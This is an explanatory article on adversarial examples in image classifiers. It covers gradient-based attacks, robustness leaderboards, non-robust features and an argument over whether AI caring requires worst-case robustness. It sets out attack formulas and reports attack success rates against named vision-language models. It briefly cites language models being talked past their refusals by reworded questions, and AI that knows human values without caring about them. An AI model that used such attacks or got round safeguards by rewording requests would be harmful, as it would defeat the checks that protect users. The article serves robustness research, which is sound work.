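# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and whether caring requires worst-case robustness

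## What do misclassified images have to do with caring?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or built to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. A classifier can be right about nearly every ordinary photograph and still label a panda a gibbon after a change too small for a person to notice. Much of the research treats this as a security problem, since people use such programs in face recognition and self-driving cars. The failures also serve as evidence in a philosophical dispute about what it takes to have a concept or a value. Some people infer from them that a system can have a concept, and perhaps a value, even though it fails on inputs built to defeat it. Others infer that the system never had the concept, and they are correspondingly more pessimistic about values.

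### How an attack on a classifier works

To a computer, a photograph is a long list of numbers that record how bright each pixel is in each colour. A classifier uses that list to compute a score for each category it can name, then picks the category with the highest score. In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy (2015) gives typical sizes of roughly 100,000 numbers for the input and 1,000 scores for the output, one for each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Several million adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine how the classifier computes the scores from the input.

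Training sets the parameters. Given a picture of a banana, a standard procedure computes how fast the banana score would change as each parameter increased. This rate is called the gradient. If a parameter has a gradient of −3, raising it by 0.0001 lowers the banana score by about 0.0003. Training nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that raises the correct score, then repeats this for each of the other pictures in the collection.

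An attack keeps the parameters fixed and runs the same calculation on the pixels, to find how the score for some wrong category, say "cat", would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker then nudges every pixel of the banana picture in the direction that raises the cat score. Karpathy points out that this needs no change to the program's code. An attacker who cannot see the parameters can still estimate the gradient by making small changes to the picture and watching the scores.

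Christian Szegedy and colleagues brought the effect to wide attention in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). They had expected a network that recognises objects well to tolerate small changes to an image, because a small change does not turn one kind of object into another. Instead, they could alter the network's answer on ordinary test images by searching for the change, called a perturbation, that most increased its error. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) summarise that work as finding that the altered ImageNet pictures were indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye and often fooled other networks with a different design or different training images. In their tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter (2018) credit a second group with similar results in 2013 and list related research on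 attacking learning systems going back to 2004.

The panda comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who wanted a faster method than Szegedy's search. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they had added a faint pattern that looks like static, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. One line of algebra produces the pattern:

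$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the parameters, and $J$ the cost, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of that cost with respect to each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, $\epsilon$. That amount is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. In the panda picture it was 0.007, slightly less than one step on the 256-step scale that ordinary image files use for brightness. A standard PNG file therefore could not record the change, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

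Elsayed and colleagues also define an adversarial example as one that someone designed to cause a mistake. Two common misunderstandings are that it must be imperceptible and that it must conflict with human judgement. If the definition required disagreement with people, nobody could ever build an adversarial example for a person, and whether anyone can ought to be settled by experiment. Saying what counts as a mistake is harder, because an altered photograph is no longer a photograph of anything. They adopt the usual convention that the correct label for the altered image is the one people gave to the original, assuming that a small perturbation does not change what the picture shows.

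### Average-case and worst-case error

People usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary, unaltered test images that it gets right. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set this familiar goal beside a stricter one. In their notation, with the budget written out, the two quantities are:

$$\text{average-case error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

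$$\text{worst-case error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$D$ is the population from which the images come, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. $L$ is the loss, a penalty for a bad answer. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average-case error is the share of ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. The condition under "max" limits the perturbation $\delta$ to changing each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. The worst-case error is also an average over images, but an attacker who knows the model first chooses the most damaging perturbation of each image within that limit. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this error, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack.

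Average error and worst-case error can be very far apart. Suppose a classifier correctly labels all but one in a billion of the pictures within a photograph's budget. Someone who tried a few thousand of them at random would almost certainly find no errors. The worst-case measure still counts that photograph as a failure, because a misclassified picture exists and an attacker may pick it. Mądry and Kolter call adversarial noise a "needle in a haystack" for this reason. Low average error gives hardly any information about whether such a picture exists.

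"Worst-case" also means only the worst case within a range that someone has to specify. A small rotation of the whole picture can fool a classifier too, but it may fall outside the range because it can change individual pixels by far more than $\epsilon$. The formula also averages over images, so a model could score well and still fail on a few photographs. For a large network, researchers can't compute the maximum directly. They have to search for it, and as Mądry and colleagues observe, they can never be certain that a given attack has found the most damaging perturbation, so when an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak.

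### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that changes too small to see can have such a large effect mainly because an image has very many dimensions, and small changes across all of them add up. Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. In Karpathy's example with ten inputs, a score above zero means category 1 and a score below zero means category 0. The attacker moves each input by 0.5, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative.

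| Input | Weight | Input × weight | Altered input | Altered input × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −4 | 1 | −4 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Score** | | **−3** | | **2** |

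Each of the ten changes adds 0.5 to the score, raising it from −3 to 2. This raises the probability of category 1 from about 5% to 88% under the standard formula for converting a score $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

A change of 0.5 is not tiny compared with inputs of this size, but with more inputs, a much smaller change can have the same effect. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, the aligned change moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$ even though the limit on the change to each input, $\epsilon$, stays the same. A small colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 inputs. With weights of size 1, as in the table, changing each input by about 0.0004 would shift the score by the same 5 points.

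Random noise of the same size usually moves the score much less. If a coin flip decides whether each of the ten inputs moves up or down by 0.5, some changes raise the score and others lower it, and on average they cancel. To lift the score from −3 to above zero, at least nine of the ten flips must match the signs of the weights, which happens in 11 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, or about 1%. With many more inputs, the chance becomes negligible. Random changes typically shift the score by only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, so the aligned perturbation is stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. For the 12,288 inputs, that factor is about 111. The aligned change moves the score by 5, while random noise of equal size typically moves it by less than 0.05. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, cite the same square-root law for both linear classifiers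 and a more general class, with the size of the perturbation measured over the whole image.

The effect occurs in classifiers that work well. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits. When they altered the digits with $\epsilon$ at 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank paper and 1 is full ink, it misclassified 99% of them. People can see a change of that size but still read the digits easily.

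Designers build deep networks mostly from nearly linear components, which make training easier, though the networks as a whole are not linear. The method behind the panda picture treats the network as if it were linear near the image. Goodfellow and colleagues count the method's success as evidence that near-linearity causes these errors. One deep network for handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A committee of twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, still got 91.1% wrong. Adding random noise to the training images hardly helped, leaving the error rate between 86% and 91%. These results make near-linearity a credible cause, but they don't show that it is the only one, and Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their hypothesis doesn't explain some of the errors that different models share.

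### From recognising to caring

Misclassified images bear on caring if a machine has to learn what is good from examples, much as a classifier learns what a bird is. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) warns that we may think we have trained a machine to recognise birds when it has learned "a squiggly alien set" of images, one that leaves out many obvious birds and includes many obvious non-birds. A learned notion of human welfare might be wrong in the same way. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, quoted in Willison (2024), is reminded of image classification by language models, which refuse to explain how to end humanity but will answer if the question is reworded in any of countless ways. In image classification, he notes, the goal was very simple, yet researchers still struggled for years to find defences that worked.

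Knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A con artist may understand exactly what a victim holds dear and be interested in it only as a way to get money. Caring about something means being moved by it for its own sake. Writers on AI safety use the stock phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care" for a machine that understands what people value but isn't motivated by it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) grants that an AI could know what "honesty" or "helpfulness" means without being motivated by either, though he thinks that having such concepts early in training makes them more likely to end up shaping its motives. So showing that a system has the concept of welfare would leave open whether it cares about anyone's welfare.

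With that distinction in place, one can set out the hopeful argument from image classifiers as follows.

1. Image classifiers that are right about nearly every ordinary picture fail in the worst case: for most pictures, some small perturbation makes them wrong.
2. Such a classifier nevertheless has the concepts in question, such as *panda* or *cat*.
3. Caring stands to worst-case failure as concept possession does. Failure of this kind rules out caring if, and only if, it rules out having a concept.
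4. Therefore, worst-case failure is compatible with caring.

A worst-case failure of caring would occur when a system that ordinarily looks after people's interests acts against them, perhaps in response to an artfully worded request. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only that finding an input on which a system behaves badly does not by itself refute the claim that the system cares. It gives no reason to think that any existing system cares about anything.

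The reverse argument combines premises 1 and 3 with the negation of premise 2. Anything that had the concept *panda* would not fail to recognize a panda because of a change that leaves the animal in plain view. The classifier must therefore have learned something else, which happens to agree with the concept on ordinary photographs. By premise 3, a system whose good conduct fails on a well-chosen input does not care either, but has something that happens to produce the same conduct as caring in ordinary situations.

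Adversarial examples have long been read as evidence that classifiers don't learn the concepts behind their labels. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers with excellent test results are not learning "the true underlying concepts", and compared them to a Potemkin village, a facade with nothing behind it. Mądry and colleagues wrote more mildly that current models do not learn the concepts "in a robust manner", which leaves open that they do learn them. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that if networks had learned all and only human concepts, such attacks would be impossible. One could conclude either that their concepts are mostly faulty or that they have learned human concepts along with non-human ones that also predict the label. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) explores the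 second possibility, suggesting that a network's apparently absurd answer may come from a useful pattern that people cannot perceive.

The pessimist can also argue without premise 3. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* holds that having a concept of the right thing is necessary, though not sufficient, for doing it. If caring about welfare likewise requires a concept of welfare, a system without that concept cannot care, whether or not the analogy works. The optimist cannot argue the same way, because a system can have the concept and still not care. The pessimist would still have to show that the failure seen with *panda* in an image classifier also occurs with *welfare* in a quite different system.

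Premise 1 can be tested by measuring the gap between clean and robust accuracy in today's classifiers, including those that have gone through adversarial training, or training on images perturbed to fool the model. Premise 2 is harder to test. It depends partly on whether the patterns that fool classifiers are real features of the images, and whether the same images fool people, who do have the concept *cat*. Most of all, it depends on what it takes to have a concept. Premise 3 fails if caring requires more robustness than having a concept does. Even if the whole hopeful argument is right, it leaves open whether a system is safe to rely on. That depends on whether an AI with imperfect concepts can act well enough. Carlsmith suggests it can, comparing it to a cat-picture classifier that doesn't need to withstand every adversarial example. It also depends on whether the answer changes when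 something is searching for the AI's failures.

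## How large is the gap between ordinary and worst-case performance today?

An ordinary image classifier, trained without defences against attack, has almost no worst-case accuracy. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports results for several such classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard test made up of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, each showing one of ten kinds of thing, such as a frog or a truck. One network classified 93.55% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. When an attacker could change each pixel value by one step on the usual brightness scale, a limit written as 1/255, its accuracy fell to 37.51%. At two steps it was 5.62%, and at eight steps, the customary limit for this test, it was zero.

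Accuracy under attack was lower on larger images. On 224-by-224-pixel photographs of 200 bird species, a single-step attack cut another ordinary network's accuracy from 73.72% to 0.15%. Part of the difference is probably because telling bird species apart is harder than telling a frog from a truck. But each bird photograph also gives an attacker 49 times as many pixel values to change, and many tiny changes add up.

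The first premise of the hopeful argument is that some small perturbation defeats the classifier on most pictures. This is true of ordinary classifiers, but less obviously true of classifiers trained to resist attack.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues proposed looking for parameters that make the worst-case loss small instead:

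$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, as before, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding parameters for which even the most damaging perturbation does little harm. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. It searches for a damaging perturbation of each picture in a batch, then adjusts the parameters to make the classifier more likely to give the altered pictures their original labels. It then searches again, because the old perturbations may not work on the new parameters.

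The search repeats the one-line method behind the panda picture, in smaller steps:

$$\delta_{t} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_{t-1}, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and "clip" cuts any pixel change larger than $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, take ten steps with $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$. They estimate that a training step done this way takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

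### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Testers measure robust accuracy by counting the images a classifier still labels correctly under the best attacks they have. Those attacks may miss a perturbation that would cause an error, so the true robust accuracy can be lower than the measured figure but not higher.

The usual test of robustness today is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning by hand. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that when more than 50 defended models were re-tested with AutoAttack, their published scores often turned out to be more than ten percentage points too high. AutoAttack scores can also be too high. On RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard, one model from 2021 scores 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% under a stronger attack tried later.

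A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one small network on the leaderboard, a proof guarantees 32.24% robust accuracy and the best attack leaves it with 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. That network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

### The leading scores

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in the documentation that they exclude some kinds of defence, including any that makes random choices while classifying, because these defences often make the attacker's search harder without making the classifier much more robust.

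| Test | Budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues (published 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Leading entry (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Ordinary | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Leading entry (first posted December 2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

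On CIFAR-10, the gap between clean and robust accuracy is about 95 points for the ordinary classifier and 20 for the leading one. On ImageNet, the gaps are about 77 and 19 points. The first premise, as worded, is therefore not established for the best defended classifiers. Under known attacks, the leading CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures, including some it gets wrong without any attack. A weaker premise is true of all of these classifiers, which is that attacks within the budget still cause many errors that ordinary testing would never reveal.

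The leaderboard is incomplete. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on it at this budget in July 2026, none newer than 2024. The ImageNet list also lacks some very large-scale work, such as *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), so its top entry may not be the best result achieved.

Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The table understates this loss because the leading robust ImageNet model is much larger than the ordinary one beside it. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.59 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 8.52 points less accurate on ImageNet. The gap is larger when robust models are compared with the best ordinary classifiers of any design. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94%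 on unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary model reaches 91%.

### Fog, blur and noise

Classifiers can also fail under distribution shift, when inputs differ from the training data but nobody chose them to fool the classifier. RobustBench covers one kind of shift, common corruptions, by adding simulated effects such as fog, blur and noise to the test images. These simulations only roughly approximate real outdoor conditions.

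The ordinary CIFAR-10 model that scores 94.78% on clean pictures and 0% under attack still gets 73.46% of the corrupted ones right. Models trained to handle corruption do much better, and the top one on that list drops only from 96.56% on clean pictures to 92.78% on corrupted ones. A corrupted picture can look far worse to a person than an attacked one, but it does less harm to the classifier because fog and noise aren't chosen to raise a wrong label's score, as an attacker's changes are.

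Adversarial robustness doesn't guarantee good performance in bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 images with the heaviest simulated fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained models got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training protects against small changes to each pixel, but heavy fog changes many pixels by a large amount. Fog is something of an exception, since adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all the corruptions in the CIFAR-10 test. Even so, the result is a problem for treating robust accuracy as a measure of how well a model has learned a category.

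### Current vision-language models

The classifiers above only choose from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary sentences, are still vulnerable even though they train on far more varied material. The attack in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) misled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 60% of attempts, its GPT-6.1 Sol in 61%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97%. An earlier attack succeeded in 40%, 40% and 85% of attempts on the same three models, so here too the apparent robustness depended on how good the attackers were. Subtracting these figures from 100 does not make them comparable with the leaderboard, because the attackers were trying to make the model report specific content that was not in the picture, which is harder than causing just any mistake.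 *Auto-ART* also cites work that found systematic weaknesses in AI agents that act on what they see.

### Would more training close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked why a problem as small as CIFAR-10 remained unsolved after ten years. One possible answer was that nobody had trained a large enough model on enough pictures. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures (CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 for training) and fitted a formula to the results. For artificial pictures of ideal quality it reduces to

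$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss, with attacked pictures included, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The exponent $\alpha$ is a fitted constant here, not the step size from before. The first two terms shrink as the model and the training set grow. $E$ does not shrink, and it is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources.

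The team used the formula to divide its computing budget between a larger model and more images, which helped it beat the previous best robust accuracy by about three points and reach 73.71%. According to the formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and getting there with the methods of 2024 would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then on sale. This forecast deserves caution because it extends far beyond the data, and a better training method would change it.

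To find out what the remaining 10% consisted of, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that their best model had misclassified. On average they classified about 64% correctly, about 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have correctly classified every image the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

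The agreement is suggestive, but three researchers are a very small sample. As Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, the 90% figure also doesn't measure human worst-case accuracy, because the attack targeted the network. Perturbations aimed at the three people might have fooled them more often.

Progress on the leaderboard since then has been slight. A method called MeanSparse appeared to raise the CIFAR-10 record to 75.28% in June 2024, but a stronger attack cut the figure to 73.10%, just below that of the model it had started from. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports consistent gains on smaller networks with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Some researchers doubt that better training recipes will be enough. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes this case using measurements of the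 dimension of a network's categories.

### The dispute over an ensemble defence

In August 2024, a quite different approach seemed to match adversarial training without the extra computation. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan gave a network several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise added, and took predictions from several of its internal layers as well as the last. For each category, they used one of the higher scores among the layers but not the highest, so that an attacker could not succeed by pushing a single layer's score to an extreme. They claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar test with a hundred categories.

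As further evidence, they started from a blank image and searched for changes that would raise the defended model's "cat" score. The result had cat-like features, where an ordinary network would have produced something like static. The defended model seemed to rely on the features that people use.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, concluded that most of the defence's apparent robustness was an artefact of weak testing. Its random noise and its way of combining predictions made the model's scores so erratic that attacks following the gradient often failed. When they altered the model so that every picture was certain to have a fooling image nearby, the original test found one only 60% of the time. With a better search, robust accuracy on 100 test pictures fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to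 14% on CIFAR-100.

Those are the corrected figures. The first version of the re-evaluation, in November 2024, put the defence's robust accuracy near zero, but it contained a mistake. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that each round of the attack had started from the previous round's altered picture without counting the changes already made, so after twenty rounds a pixel could have moved by 160 steps instead of eight. Zhang and colleagues accepted this and re-ran the tests. With the limit enforced, Fort's preliminary figure for a stronger version of the model was a little over 20% on CIFAR-100. The two sides tested different models, so 14% and 20% don't really conflict, and both are far below 48%.

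Fort's other point, that some attacks within the budget seemed to change what people saw, has held up better. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience an attacked picture of a house and another of the sea, with a short list of possible labels. Most people called the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the model had. This was a demonstration with only two pictures, not a controlled experiment, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own successful perturbations looked like anything recognizable. Still, if a picture now looks like a road to people, it's odd to count "road" as an error by the model.

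### When is a changed answer an error?

An altered picture is usually scored against its original label, but at 8/255 on very small pictures that label sometimes no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of their 2,629 pictures invalid because too few of four judges (three people and GPT-4) could still find the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. A classifier that saw exactly as people do would lose marks on such pictures, so it is unreasonable to expect a score of 100% or to treat a lower score as proof that a system is missing the concept.

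A budget of 8/255 allows visible changes, though writers often describe it as imperceptible. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people whether bird photographs had been tampered with, and at this budget they noticed more than 80% of the time. Someone who notices a faint pattern over a bird may still recognize the bird. But a limit on the size of a change doesn't distinguish a harmless blemish from a change to what the picture shows.

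An alternative is to score the model against what people see in the altered picture. Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' model from 73.71% to 79.49%. The model still misclassifies 1,902 pictures that count as recognisable, which is most of its original failures and about a fifth of the original test. Robust models also disagree with people on images outside any perturbation budget. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images designed to make such models disagree with one another. Seventeen other robust models, not used to generate the images, matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

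For ordinary classifiers, the choice of rule hardly matters. Redgrave and Czajka's network lost more than half its accuracy when each pixel changed by one brightness step. Their volunteers mostly failed to notice the change, and it is very unlikely that so small a change would turn a picture of a frog into a picture of something else.

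## Are the features that fool classifiers real features of the images?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that when a change of one brightness step makes a classifier call a frog a truck, the change carries a real clue to "truck". The clue helps classifiers label ordinary photographs, but people don't notice it. If so, the wrong answer isn't meaningless, as it would be under another natural explanation, that the classifier was responding to noise because of some accident of its training. A pessimist may still say that the clue has little to do with the concept *truck*.

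### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any rule that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. In a task with two categories, write the correct label $y$ as +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature $f$ is useful if its value tends to agree in sign with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

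It is robustly useful if the agreement survives an attacker who alters every image to reduce it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and "inf" means the lowest value the attacker can reach. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong category.

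An invented example shows why a classifier would rely on such a feature. Suppose it measures ear shape and a faint texture. Ear shape averages +1 on cats and −1 on dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The texture averages only +0.1 on cats and −0.1 on dogs, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The texture is the better clue because it varies so little within each group. If both measurements are normally distributed and independent within each group, the most accurate classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for ear shape and 40 for the texture. This classifier gets 98.7% of animals right, while one using ear shape alone would get 84.1%.

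A typical cat scores $1 \times 1 + 40 \times 0.1 = 5$, and any score above zero means "cat". If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.15, ear shape can drop to 0.85 and texture to −0.05. The score becomes $0.85 - 2 = -1.15$, and the classifier outputs "dog". Ear shape is a robust feature here, and texture is a non-robust one.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for normally distributed data. The attacker's limit depends only on the size of a change, while the change's effect on the classifier depends on how much that measurement normally varies. This mismatch creates the vulnerability. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears over texture. Adversarial training does, but it somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

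### Taking the non-robust features out of the training pictures

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on pictures without them should produce a robust classifier. Nobody can edit such features out by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, say of a frog, they picked another at random, say of a ship, and adjusted the ship's pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded as it had to the frog. They labelled the result "frog". Features that the robust network doesn't use stayed roughly as they were in the ship picture. Because the ship had been chosen at random, those features no longer helped to predict the label.

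They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. The budget in this experiment limits the change over the whole image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 allows every pixel value to change by a little over two brightness steps.

| Training pictures | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
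|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered through a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Filtered through an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

The last row is a control that repeats the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. This gives no robustness, so blending the pictures can't explain the filtered network's robustness. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered that network's score by no more than two points.

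Changing the pictures alone therefore made a network noticeably more robust, but not nearly as robust as adversarial training does. Some of the gap arises because the network was trained on filtered pictures and tested on unfiltered ones. At the smaller budget, its robust accuracy was 62% on filtered test pictures and 48% on ordinary ones. Even so, the experiment is better evidence that features of the data are one cause of the vulnerability than that they are the whole cause.

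### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own to teach a network to classify. They proceeded as follows.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture, choose a target label, usually a wrong one.
3. Perturb the picture, within the budget of 0.5, until the classifier gives the target label.
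4. Store the altered picture under the target label and discard the correct one.
5. Train a new network on these pictures only, then test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the targets at random. In the other, the target was always the next category on the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer "dog". A person looking through that training set would find every label wrong. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and, allowing larger perturbations, on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal categories into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

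| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is the stronger evidence, although it is the lower score. In that training set, every image that looks like a bird is labelled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call the birds in the test set cats and get almost nothing right. To recognise real cats, the trained network must have learned something that the perturbations added to the bird pictures and that unaltered cat pictures also contain.

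Several checks support this reading. Only 16.2% of the network's answers on ordinary pictures followed the shifted labels. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network, so that few non-robust clues went into the pictures, the result reversed, with 5.8% of answers correct and 65.5% following the shifted labels. The networks trained on the ordinary perturbations also scored 44% and 55% on a separately collected version of the CIFAR-10 test, so they hadn't merely fitted peculiarities of the usual test.

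The same idea explains transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same useful clues, including the fragile ones, so a perturbation that fakes a clue for one network also works on the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the relabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

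If this is right, the classifier had learned a real pattern that appears in photographs of cats and helps to identify them, and the attacker faked that pattern. The pessimist then cannot say that the classifier was responding to nothing, but can still object that it gave more weight to a clue no person would use than to the animal in the middle of the picture.

### Leaks in the relabelling experiment

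Several researchers examined these results in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations had added faint traces of robust features. When the labels are random, visible features start out unrelated to them, so a perturbation towards "cat" might add enough visible cat features for a network to learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. Trained on the randomly labelled pictures, it classified 23.5% of the ordinary test set correctly, so some of the apparent success did come from robust features. Trained on the pictures with the next label on the list, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the success in the next-label version.

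Another worry is where the labels come from. In Wallace (2019), *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a network trained only briefly, to about 63% accuracy, labelled all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. Wallace then trained a new network on only the 18,768 pictures it had labelled wrongly, without perturbing any of them. The new network scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. In a stranger case, a network that recognised handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothing, and a second network trained only on those pictures and labels read 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which one model's answers pass on what it has learned to another model, even when all the answers are wrong.

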